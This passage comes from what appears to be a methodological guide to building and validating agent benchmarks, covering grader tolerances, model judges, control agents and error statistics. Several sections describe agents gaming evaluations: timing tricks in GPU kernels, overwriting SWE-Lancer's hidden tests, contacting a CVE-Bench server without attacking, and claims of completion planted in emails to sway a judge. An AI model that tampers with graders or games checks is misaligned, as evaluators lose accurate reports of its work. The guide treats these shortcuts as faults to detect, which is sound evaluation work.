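*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, corrects part of this. It repairs tasks whose outputs hardly depended on the input and adds more varied random inputs, though users have to switch those inputs on.

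Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that the updated version still makes errors in both directions. One task applies the softmax function, which turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that add up to 1. The test matrix has 393,216 columns, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The grader allows a difference of

0.0001 + 0.0001 × |reference value|

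which is about 40 times the average output. A program that writes only zeros therefore passes, and so does one that skips half the positions.

The same tolerance rejected a textbook program for multiplying a matrix by a vector. The program added the products from left to right, while the reference program used a different order, and the accumulated rounding errors made their results differ by up to 53.5. Changing only how the program handled rounding reduced the largest difference to about 0.03. A better grader would set each task's tolerance from the size of the outputs and the expected rounding error, and test several input shapes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that benchmarks of this kind still use one shape, one data type and one random seed.

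Martínez and Sorensen argue that no set of tests is enough, and that programs should come with machine-checked proofs. They used coding agents to produce programs with such proofs for all 100 of KernelBench's level 1 tasks. For 86 of these, the proof ignores rounding error, so it doesn't bound how far rounding can shift the output. A proof also covers only what its specification states, so someone still has to check that the specification describes the right task.

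### Numeric scores

Some tasks have no single correct result, only better and worse ones. An agent might have to make a program faster or train a model that predicts well. The grader measures the result and compares it with a baseline, such as the speed of an existing program or the results of human competitors.

False passes usually happen when an agent improves the measurement without improving the result. Some kernels in KernelBench appeared fast because they did their work on one processor queue while the timer measured another. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing each measured time with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 processor performs at most about 990 trillion of these per second at the precision used, so any measured time below 0.14 milliseconds is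 wrong.

Noise can cause a grader to wrongly pass or fail a result near the pass mark. Dozens of KernelBench tasks originally ran for only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between fast and slow kernels. The developers resized the tasks to take 1 to 15 milliseconds.

### How grader errors change a score

Two error rates are enough to predict how a grader will distort a score. Let p be the share of trials in which the agent really did the task. The false-fail rate f is the share of those completed trials that the grader rejects, and the false-pass rate g is the share of the other trials that it accepts. Then

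observed rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

If p = 50%, f = 10% and g = 5%, the observed rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%. Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − g) / (1 − f − g)

and (0.475 − 0.05) / 0.85 returns the true 50%. The correction works only if f and g add up to less than 1.

With these error rates, the grader understates the success rate of any agent that completes more than a third of its trials and overstates it for any agent that completes less. If f and g are the same for every agent, the expected order of the agents stays correct, but the expected gaps between their scores shrink to 85% of their real size.

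Grading errors can change the ranking of agents when the error rates differ between agents. Suppose the grader for the attendees' emails searches for the text "10:00". Agent A writes "10 a.m." in some of its emails, so the grader wrongly fails them. Agent B pastes the whole day's schedule into its emails, so the grader passes them even when they don't say which meeting moved.

| | Really completed | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Observed |
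|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 15% | 2% | 51.8% |
| Agent B | 55% | 5% | 10% | 56.8% |

Agent A is five points better than agent B but appears five points worse. More trials would only make the wrong order look more certain, so builders should estimate f and g separately for agents with different styles.

Evaluators can also correct a score by checking samples of the recorded passes and the recorded failures. In the 47.5% example, 2.5 of the 47.5 points are false passes and 5 of the other 52.5 points are false fails, so the corrected score is 47.5 − 2.5 + 5 = 50%.

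Confusing these two kinds of error rate can move the corrected score in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues discuss BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, where a check found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They treat this figure as the share of recorded verdicts that are wrong, which lowers a score of 74.9% to about 69%. If f and g were both 11.65% instead, the corrected score would be (0.749 − 0.1165) / 0.767, or 82%. The share of wrong reference queries is neither kind of error rate, so someone has to compare actual verdicts with careful human ones to find out which way to correct the score.

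### When to use a model judge

A model judge is justified when no rule can express the requirement without changing the task. A program can check who received an email about the budget review, but it can't easily tell whether an apology to a client sounds sincere. Some requirements fall in between. A message about a rescheduled meeting might give the new time as "Friday at ten" or "24 hours later than planned", so a judge could decide only whether the message makes the new time clear, while fixed checks cover the calendar and the recipients.

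*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of mix. Its 300 tasks, which include office work, video analysis and professional advice, are graded on 2,159 rubric items, about seven per task. Fixed checks decide items such as whether a file has the right contents or the agent called a forbidden tool. A model judge scores the rest, such as the quality of an explanation, often against a written reference. Graders use the trace, logs kept by the simulated services, and the final files, so they can check an agent's account of its work against independent records.

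They also tested whether a judge could do all the grading by giving it the full transcript, including every tool call, and the graders' source code. Across five agents, the fixed checks caught 27 safety violations and 118 failures to recover from a tool error. The judge missed 12 of the violations and 15 of the failures. Human reviewers who did not know which method had flagged each case agreed with the fixed checks on all 12 missed violations and 13 of the 15 missed failures.

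Giving the judge the complete service logs as well did not help. It missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean trials. It had the rule and the relevant records but did not apply the rule consistently. In a larger test with 14 agents, it missed 37 of 96 violations. These figures cover only violations that the fixed checks can detect, so they don't show how many both methods miss.

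### How to validate a model judge

The office builders test their email judge on 200 saved trials from several agents. Two people label each trial without seeing the judge's verdict, then settle their disagreements. The results might look like this:

| | People say pass | People say fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says pass | 108 | 4 |
| Judge says fail | 12 | 76 |

The false-fail rate f is 12/120 = 10% and the false-pass rate g is 4/80 = 5%, as in the first calculation above. But four false passes are too few to estimate g precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 12%, so even with f fixed at 10%, the corrected score could be anywhere from 46% to 52%.

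The judge agrees with people on 184 of the 200 trials, or 92%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. People passed 60% of the trials and the judge passed 56%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 51.2% of them. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

κ = (0.92 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.84

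The correction for chance matters most when nearly all trials have the same result. If people and the judge each passed 90% of trials, chance would produce 82% agreement, and an observed agreement of 95% would give a kappa of 0.72.

Ye and colleagues compared their judges' scores with people's scores on 300 randomly chosen items. The scores matched on 95% of the items overall, and on 94% to 96% in each of the three groups of tasks. They don't give a figure corrected for chance, so this result alone can't show how well the judges handle the less common scores. Rubrics also need checking, because a judge can agree closely with people about what a bad rubric requires and still give bad scores. Ye and colleagues had people review the rubrics of 180 tasks, and in 94.4% of them the rubric matched the ability that the task was supposed to measure.

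The builders should use one set of labelled trials to improve the judge's prompt and another to measure the judge's errors, because a prompt tuned on the same trials used to test it will look more accurate than it is. The second set should include empty replies, confident wrong answers, and emails that contain a sentence such as "This message meets all the requirements", to test whether the judge accepts the agent's claim as evidence.

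Benchmark designers should run the judge several times on each saved trial and report how often the verdict changes. Taking the majority verdict reduces random variation, but not errors the judge makes every time.

A judge's verdicts are comparable over time only if the model version, prompt and settings stay the same. The choice of model can change scores substantially, as Ye and colleagues found in dialogue tasks where one model plays both the user and the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 in these roles, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 65.8% of the tasks in all three trials and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. With GPT-5.4 in these roles, Gemini fell to 34.2% and GPT-5.4 to 47.4%, so their order reversed. Part of the change may come from the simulated user, because the user and judge models changed together. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the three agents with either model as judge, so a judge's bias toward its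 own model family doesn't explain its lead.

The office benchmark's builders publish the judge model's prompt and exact version, and save each verdict with its explanation. If the provider withdraws the model, they test the replacement on the same labelled trials and use it to regrade the old records before comparing scores.

### Partial credit or pass and fail

A grader with several checks can report a single pass-or-fail verdict or a fraction. For the budget review, the builders could give 0.4 for moving the meeting and 0.2 for telling each of the three attendees. An agent that forgets to tell one attendee scores 0.8. The fraction shows that the agent nearly succeeded, which helps a developer find the fault. The task has still failed for the user, because someone will miss the meeting.

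Averages of partial credit can hide whether an agent finishes tasks. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks and makes no progress on the rest averages 60%. An agent that gets 0.6 on every task also averages 60%, but it never finishes one, so unlike the first it wouldn't be much use as an assistant.

Claw-Eval uses partial credit and a pass mark together. Each trial's score is

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

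and a trial passes at 0.75. Completion is the weighted total of the rubric items. Robustness is the share of tool types that the agent got working again after an injected error, and it counts as 1 if no errors occurred. Safety is 1 unless the agent breaks one of the 125 rules about forbidden actions, which apply in 86 tasks. A single violation makes it 0, so good work elsewhere can't offset it.

In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people named Zhang. The agent earns most of the completion credit if it asks which one is meant, but its score drops to zero if it messages any of them without asking. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three trials.

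The main Claw-Eval results come from runs without injected errors, so robustness was always 1. Under the formula, an agent that does nothing then scores 0.2, and an agent can reach the pass mark of 0.75 without finishing the task, with a completion of (0.75 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 69%. The ranking of models changed little when Ye and colleagues varied the pass mark from 0.70 to 0.80, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

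Partial credit can also reward the builders' preferred method instead of the result. If the rubric gives points for searching the calendar, an agent that finds the meeting in an email loses those points even though its method is equally good. Rubric items should describe results that matter to the user or rules stated in the task instruction.

The office benchmark's main score counts a task as done only if every required check passes, because it is meant to measure how often an assistant finishes the job. The builders also save the result of each check, so a developer can see that an agent usually moves the meeting but often forgets an attendee. A benchmark of month-long research projects might do better with partial credit as its main score, because a pass rate near zero would hide differences between agents. In both cases, the builders should set the weights and the pass mark before they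 see any agent's results.

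## Testing the tasks and graders before release

Each of the 120 office tasks now has an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a grader, often all written by the same author. Many faults appear only when these parts run together. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

Builders can catch many such flaws with *control agents*, which are simple scripts whose correct verdict the builders know in advance. The order of the tests is:

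| What runs | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The task is impossible, or the grader rejects correct work |
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The starting state already counts as done |
| An agent that answers at random | Fail | The answer is easy to guess |
| A script that takes a shortcut | Fail | The grader checks a by-product of the work |
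| A correct solution by another route | Pass | The grader accepts only one method |
| Weak and strong agents, in pilot trials | Mixed | Depends on the pattern and the traces |

The scripts come first because they need no language model and cost almost nothing to run. Builders need both the reference solution and the idle agent because each exposes a grader fault that the other misses. If a grader crashes and gives every trial 0, only the reference solution reveals the problem, since the idle agent is supposed to fail. The idle agent catches a grader that always writes 1, because it passes when it should fail.

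### Running the reference solution

The builders run each reference solution in a fresh container and grade the result, as Harbor's "oracle" agent does. A pass shows that the task has at least one solution and that the grader accepts it. If the solution fails, someone has to inspect the final state to find the cause. Suppose the task is to schedule a meeting for Friday at 10:00 and email the three attendees. If the meeting is on the calendar at that time and all three have their emails, the grader is at fault. Otherwise, the fault is in the solution or the environment.

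Running the reference solution only once can miss intermittent faults. Suppose the mail server starts too late in one container out of ten. The chance of missing this fault is 90% with one run, 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰) and 4% with 30. The office benchmark's builders therefore run each solution 30 times, and they ask another team to do some of the runs on its own machines.

This test can't catch a mistake the author made in both the solution and the grader. For example, if the author misread the calendar's time zone in both, the solution moves the review to the wrong hour and the grader accepts it.

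### Control agents that must fail

The idle agent, which stops without calling any tool, should fail all 120 office tasks, including the 12 in which the agent should decline the request. It would have passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

Two variants are worth adding. One does no work but writes "Done, everyone has been told", which catches graders that accept the agent's closing message as proof of the work. The other answers every request with "Sorry, I can't do that." It should fail even when the request is forbidden, because the office tasks require the agent to explain why it is refusing.

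A random agent picks a random answer of the right type, or calls tools with random names and dates. The builders run it many times to measure how often it passes by luck. If a task asks which of three suppliers made the lowest offer, a guess is right a third of the time. Five such tasks would add an average of 1.7 passes, or 1.4 percentage points, to the score of an agent that guessed without reading any emails. If the tasks also asked for the price, a guess would almost never pass.

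Shortcut scripts take more thought, because the builders have to list what each type of grader inspects and look for a way to produce it without doing the work. In the budget-review task, a script could send three blank emails, or create an empty event called "Budget review" on Friday and delete the real one.

Benchmark designers can produce more of these scripts with little effort by leaving out one step of the reference solution at a time. The budget-review solution, for example, should fail without the email to one attendee. If it still passes, either the grader doesn't check that step or the step was unnecessary.

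Some agents take shortcuts by tampering with the grader. The benchmark SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. A control script that tried to replace them with tests that always pass would have revealed this before release.

### A shortcut that got every answer right

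In November 2026, the AI company Hugging Face published *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), which recommends starting from existing open tasks and testing the evaluation itself before running any models. Ghosh and two colleagues demonstrate this by rebuilding a Terminal-Bench task for a physics laboratory that wants an agent to analyse its measurements of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

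The measurements are Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light. In graphene, the ratio between two peaks in the spectrum indicates how many defects the sheet has. The agent is supposed to *fit* the peaks, which means adjusting the position, width and height of a curve until it follows the data.

PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide to building agent evaluations, describes how the researchers tested their grader on eight tasks with synthetic spectra. They wrote a script that read off the peak heights without fitting anything, and its ratio matched the expected one on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the researchers added a check on the fitted values of each peak.

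The script's passes would have been false only if the task required more than the ratio, because a laboratory that needed only the ratio could have used these eight results. The stricter grader is fair as long as the instruction asks for the fitted values. Builders who care only about the ratio could instead add spectra with overlapping peaks, where reading off the heights gives a wrong ratio.

### A second correct solution

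The next control is a correct solution that uses a different method from the reference solution. Its author should see only the instruction and the environment, not the reference solution or the grader. For the budget review, this person might create a new event on Friday and delete the old one instead of changing the original event's start time.

If the grader rejects this result, the builders have to decide whether they meant to allow it. If they did, they correct the grader. If they need the original event to be kept, for example because it has documents attached, they add that requirement to the instruction.

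The office builders may already have more solutions for testing their graders. They timed two people on all 120 tasks to set the difficulty levels, and if they saved the calendars and mailboxes afterwards, they can grade those 240 results too. Some failures will be human mistakes, but the rest will point to unclear instructions or graders that are too narrow.

### Pilot trials with weak and strong agents

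Control scripts test only anticipated behaviour, so the builders then run real agents, ideally at least one weak and one strong. The cost can be estimated from *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on 40 tasks with calendars, email, reminders and notes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 77.1 out of 100, and cost $6.55 per task. MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest, 47.5, and cost $0.17 per task. At those prices, three trials by each of these two models on all 120 office tasks would cost 360 × ($6.55 + $0.17), or about $2,400.

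The results on each task fall into one of four patterns:

| Weak agent | Strong agent | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Little; a sound task often looks like this |
| Passes | Passes | Whether the task is easy or has a shortcut |
| Fails | Fails | Whether the task is hard or broken |
| Passes | Fails | Whether the grader rejects a method that the strong agent prefers |

With three trials per agent, any of these patterns can occur by chance, so they only show where to look first. The difficulty levels help because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, repeated failure on easy tasks may mean the tasks are impossible, and an agent that succeeds only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

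Researchers repaired the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench after agents in mock runs consistently passed the check for one type of attack. This was suspicious because agents rarely succeed every time at a difficult task. An agent with an even chance of carrying out the attack would pass eight runs out of eight with a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. The check recorded a success whenever anything contacted a particular server, and agents could contact that server directly without attacking the application. After the researchers closed that connection, agents' success rates fell by 10%.

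CVE-Bench also had a fault that a shortcut script could have exposed. For another type of attack, the grader searched a log for a certain command, but the command could appear there without having run. This check overstated agents' success by 32.5 percentage points.

A task that every agent in the pilot passes may be faulty, or it may just be easy, like adding a name to a meeting. The builders can tell which by reading a few of the traces.

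### Reading the traces

The score alone doesn't show why an agent failed. In the graphene example, the model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 trials. PyTorchKR reports that 11 of these left no result file and only two contained a wrong fit, but someone who saw only the score might think the model was bad at fitting peaks. Each model tried the eight tasks three times, for 24 trials. If the 13 failures come from those 24, gpt-oss-120b produced a file in 13 trials, and the fit was right in 11 of them.

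When an output file is missing, either the agent or the benchmark may be at fault. An agent that stops halfway through the task has failed. But if an agent saved a correct result in a different folder because the instructions didn't name one, the task needs to be fixed. If the agent was still working when time ran out, the time limit may be too short.

Time limits can greatly affect scores. PyTorchKR describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which switching the agent harness from Codex to Terminus-2, with the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time, so the auditors attributed it more to the time limit than to ability. If many pilot trials end exactly at the limit, builders can change it before release without making any published scores out of date.

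Faults in the environment can also look like mistakes by the agent. In Liang and colleagues' tests, 95.4% of the runs that did not pass involved missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to calendars, email or other tools. They attribute these to the agents, but a calendar server that silently dropped changes would leave the same final state. The trace shows whether the agent made the right tool call and what the server returned.

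The office pilot produces 720 traces, too many to read them all closely. The builders read every trial that ended in an error or at the time limit, the strong agent's failures on level 1 tasks, and the weak agent's passes on level 3 tasks. They also read a random sample of the remaining passes, because a false pass would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Human review and what it costs in coverage

Builders need subject experts to judge whether a task resembles real work and whether its expected answer is acceptable, because scripts and pilots can't show either.

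Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks from Stanford University and the Terminal-Bench team, has a two-stage review for tasks. Researchers first submit a proposal, and reviewers decide whether the work is scientifically grounded and worth measuring. If they approve it, the researchers build the task and submit it as a *pull request*, a proposed addition to the benchmark's code. Scientists from the field then judge whether the task is valid and realistic, technical reviewers inspect its construction and grader, and a final reviewer, the "bar raiser", checks its overall quality.

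| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 920 | – |
| Approved proposals | 464 | 50% |
| Pull requests | 386 | 83% |
| Accepted for version 0.1 | 70 | 18% |

Reviewing proposals before building tasks screened out 456 ideas and saved the work of building them. Of the 386 tasks that researchers submitted, 316 did not make the first release, though some may enter the benchmark later. At the same overall acceptance rate of 7.6%, the builders of the office tasks would need almost 1,600 proposals to get 120 tasks. Their rate should be much higher, since routine office tasks don't have to be hard for the best agents.

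Strict selection can leave gaps in coverage. The 70 accepted tasks span 20 fields. Biology has eight tasks, but six fields, including climate science, ecology and civil engineering, have only one each, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence of how well agents perform in them.

Selection also changes what the total score means. Reviewers rejected tasks that the best systems already solved easily and tasks whose results a program could not verify objectively. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 with the agent harness Claude Code, solved 30.0% of the remaining tasks. That figure would be a poor estimate of how much of a scientist's everyday computing the agent could do. Small differences in the ranking also mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4%, a difference of two passes in 210 trials.

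Benchmark builders can prevent gaps in coverage by tracking the acceptance rate for each task category. Suppose reviewers of an office-work benchmark accept 60% of the scheduling drafts but only 20% of the correspondence drafts, because graders for emails are harder to write. Forty drafts of each would yield 24 scheduling tasks and 8 correspondence tasks. To reach 30 of each, the builders need about 50 scheduling drafts and 150 correspondence drafts. Lowering the standard for correspondence would let them reach 30 sooner, but most of the faulty tasks would then be in that category.

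### Using a model for the first review

Language models can find many faults before a human reviewer sees the task. In Liang and colleagues' system, one agent writes the task with its environment and grader, and a separate agent checks them. The checker confirms that no parts are missing, that the grading is objective and runs as a program, and that the task contains the intended kinds of difficulty. It also builds the environment twice from a clean state and compares the files, calendars, reminders, notes and emails. Any difference means two agents could start the same task under different conditions.

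The checker scored each task out of 100. Tasks that scored 80 or below went back to the writing agent with a list of problems. Tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair, and each accepted task took one to two hours and cost $35 to $40. People then checked that the accepted tasks were realistic and complete, with clear instructions, correct expected results and a grader that matched the rubric.

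At that price, 120 tasks would cost $4,200 to $4,800. The main benefit for the office builders would be freeing human reviewers from dealing with missing files and environments that differ between builds, so they can focus on whether a request is realistic and the expected result is right.

However, the checker doesn't solve the task, so its approval can't replace a reference solution that passes. A task can also lose points for a serious problem with its grader and still total more than 80, so the office builders use the same kind of checks but require a task to pass each one separately. They also add ten deliberately faulty tasks, with faults such as a missing attendee or a grader that doesn't check the date. If the checker finds only six of the ten, the human reviewers know not to rely on its approval.

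### A release test for the office benchmark

The builders write down which results block release before they run the tests, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a fault when the deadline is close. A task can't go into the release if:

- its reference solution fails in any of the 30 runs;
- an idle agent, a shortcut script or an incomplete solution passes;
- a random agent passes more than 1% of the time;
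- the grader rejects a second solution that the instruction allows;
- two people who read a pilot trace agree that the verdict was wrong;
- no agent has solved it and no person has completed it from the instruction alone.

A benchmark can be released even if agents score low on it. It can also include a task that every agent fails, provided that a person has completed the task and the agents failed at the part meant to be hard.

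After repairing a task, the builders rerun all its tests, because a repair that loosens the grader may let it accept a shortcut. If the fault is in shared code, they retest every task that uses it. For example, 70 graders might use the same function to read emails, and if it ignores the date, the builders have to retest all 70 tasks. If they can't repair a task, they replace it with a new one from the same category and level, to keep ten tasks in each cell of the table.

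In a full manual check, someone other than the task's author carries out the task, compares each part of the grader with the instruction and reads the pilot traces. If this takes an hour per task, checking all 120 takes 120 hours. Zhu and colleagues suggest sampling when resources are limited, and the office builders start with 30 tasks. They choose these at random after all the repairs, because a sample of the tasks that looked suspicious would not represent the rest.

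Suppose the reviewers find no faults in the 30. If a share p of all tasks is faulty, the probability of drawing 30 sound ones is

(1 − p)³⁰

With p = 10%, this is 0.9³⁰ = 4.2%, so a clean sample would be unlikely. The 95% limit is the value of p at which the probability is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

If the builders check a sample of 30 tasks and find no faults, up to about 10% of all the tasks could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks checked gives nearly the same limit. To lower the limit to 5%, the builders would have to check 59 tasks and find no faults.

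The formula assumes the sample is a tiny fraction of the full set. This sample covers a quarter of the benchmark, so an exact calculation for 120 tasks lowers the limit to nine faulty tasks, or 7.5%. Both limits assume the reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only four out of five, the 9.5% limit rises to about 12%.

If the reviewers find even one fault in the 30 tasks, the limit rises to about 15%, and the builders postpone the release. They look for the same fault in the other tasks, repair what they find and draw another 30 from the 90 unreviewed tasks.

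A clean sample is enough for a first release if the builders publish the limit along with the scores. This would be better than usual, since Zhu and colleagues found no acknowledgement of design or implementation weaknesses in eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed. But nine faulty tasks could move an agent's score by as much as 7.5 percentage points. If people will use the benchmark to choose between agents that are only a few points apart, the builders should spend the other 90 hours checking every task before release.

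## Running agents and reporting the uncertainty

Suppose an agent completes 78 of the 120 office tasks on Tuesday and 74 on Wednesday, with nothing changed between the runs. Its score has dropped from 65% to 62% by chance. Chance is one of five reasons a score can change, and running more trials does not address all of them.

| Source of variation | Example | Do more trials per task reduce it? | Remedy |
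|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the builders drew | Another 120 requests would be a little easier or harder | No | More tasks |
| Chance between trials | The agent forgets an attendee one time in four | Yes | More trials |
| Agent harness | One harness cuts off long emails | No | Name it, and try a second one |
| Time and token budget | A slow agent runs out of time | No | State it, and try a larger one |
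| Infrastructure | The model's servers are busy in the afternoon | Only the part that changes between trials | Match the machines and spread the trials over several days |

### How much the same agent varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary by chance between runs. They tested every combination of three models, two agent harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. (The *temperature* sets how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, it should always pick the most likely one.) The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who runs the benchmark once before a change and once after it could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

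Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs identical, because rounding in the model's calculations depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. In two runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B began a repair to the web framework Django with the same 93 tokens. In one run, it then searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

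A temperature of 0 can also change the ability being measured. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even when the average stays the same. At a lower temperature, a model may always get a question right that it previously answered correctly 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it previously answered correctly 40% of the time. The variation is then between questions, and running each question more times can't reduce it.

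An agent's results vary much more on some tasks than on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent ran five times on 32 test cases. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. A developer should start with the tasks that had mixed results, since the agent can evidently do them but not dependably.

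### The standard error of one score

If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the *standard error* measures how far the score would typically be from the score on the whole population. With one trial per task, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. For an agent that completes half the tasks:

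| Part of the office benchmark | Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 120 | 4.6 points | 41% to 59% |
| One category | 30 | 9.1 points | 32% to 68% |
| One cell (category and level) | 10 | 15.8 points | 19% to 81% |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The cells of ten tasks help balance the benchmark, but ten tasks are too few to score each cell separately with much precision.

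The formula works poorly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. In the builders' first draft, agent A completed one of ten information tasks, for which the formula gives an interval from −9% to 29%. If the agent had failed all ten, the standard error would be zero. The *Wilson interval*, which most statistics programs can calculate, avoids both problems and gives 2% to 40% for one success in ten.

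Category weights also affect the standard error. In the design with 30 tasks per category, agent A scored 45% with equal weights and 60% with weights that match real use. Combining the errors of the four categories gives a standard error of 3.9 points with equal weights and 4.6 points with real-use weights. The second is larger because the 30 scheduling tasks carry half the weight.

If the reader cares only about these 120 tasks, for example because they are the company's entire list of routine requests, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the calculation should include only random variation between trials. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of performance. Anyone who reports a score with a "±" should therefore explain which sources of uncertainty it includes.

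Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness at 83.4% ± 2.2, from five trials on each of 89 tasks. If we treat those tasks as a sample of command-line tasks in general, the standard error would be between 1.8 points (if the five trials on each task were independent) and 3.9 points (if they always agreed). A 95% interval would then extend at least 3.5 points each way, so ± 2.2 is too narrow to be one. It could be a single standard error, or it could reflect only the variation between trials on these 89 tasks.

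### Correcting for related tasks and repeated trials

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Three wordings of each of 40 tasks, for example, would not be 120 independent tasks. Miller's correction adds a term for tasks in the same group:

SE²(corrected) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum includes every such pair in both orders. The product is positive when both tasks pass or both fail.

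With 120 tasks in 40 groups of three, there are 40 × 6 = 240 ordered pairs of different tasks within groups. If the agent completes half the tasks and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the product of a pair's deviations from the mean score averages 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The added term is 240 × 0.125 / 120² = 0.0021, as large as the original SE². The standard error rises from 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points, the same as it would be with 60 independent tasks.

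The correction matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Repeated trials of a task are also related, so five trials on each of the 120 tasks do not count as 600 independent results. The simplest solution is to average the trials for each task first and then calculate the error from the spread of the 120 averages:

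SE = √(Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

Extra trials reduce only part of this error. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the tasks and a part from the trials:

SE² = (V_tasks + V_trials / K) / n

where K is the number of trials per task. In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_trials 1/6. For 120 tasks, this gives:

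| Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points |
| No limit | 2.6 points |

Treating the 600 trials as independent would give an error of 2.0 points, which is too low, because even unlimited trials on the same tasks could not reduce the error that far. The builders of the office benchmark choose five trials per task. If they had money for twice as many trials, they would do better to spend it on writing more tasks.

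### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agents A and B each attempt all 120 tasks once:

| | B completes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completes | 52 | 20 | 72 |
| A fails | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 58 | 62 | 120 |

A scores 60% and B scores 48.3%. A *paired comparison* looks at the difference on each task, which is +1 on the 20 tasks that only A completes, −1 on the six that only B completes, and 0 on the other 94. The average difference is 14/120, or 11.7 percentage points, and its standard error is

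√(26 − 14²/120) / 120 = 4.1 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from 3.6 to 19.7 points. (Miller divides by n − 1 when calculating the variance, which moves the upper end to 19.8.)

If the agents had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(4.5² + 4.6²) = 6.4 points, and the interval would run from −0.9 to 24.2, which includes zero. Pairing gives a more precise estimate because mostly the same tasks are hard for A and B, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Pairing needs no additional trials, but it requires each agent's result on every task, which a leaderboard that shows only totals doesn't provide.

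When two agents attempted the same tasks, checking whether the intervals around their scores overlap is too strict a test of whether one is better. The separate intervals here, 51% to 69% for A and 39% to 57% for B, overlap even though the paired difference is clearly above zero. Readers often use this check, and AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government evaluators, suggests that overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to call one model better.

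A second calculation supports that conclusion. If the agents were equally good, each of the 26 tasks that only one of them completed would be equally likely to go to either. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about 0.9% of the time.

That figure applies to a single planned comparison. Six agents form 15 pairs, so some pairs may look different by luck. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 15, which gives 0.33%, and the difference between A and B no longer passes. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the results. It applies this method to six language models and 1,497 questions, and concludes that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered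 errors, so builders don't have to program them.

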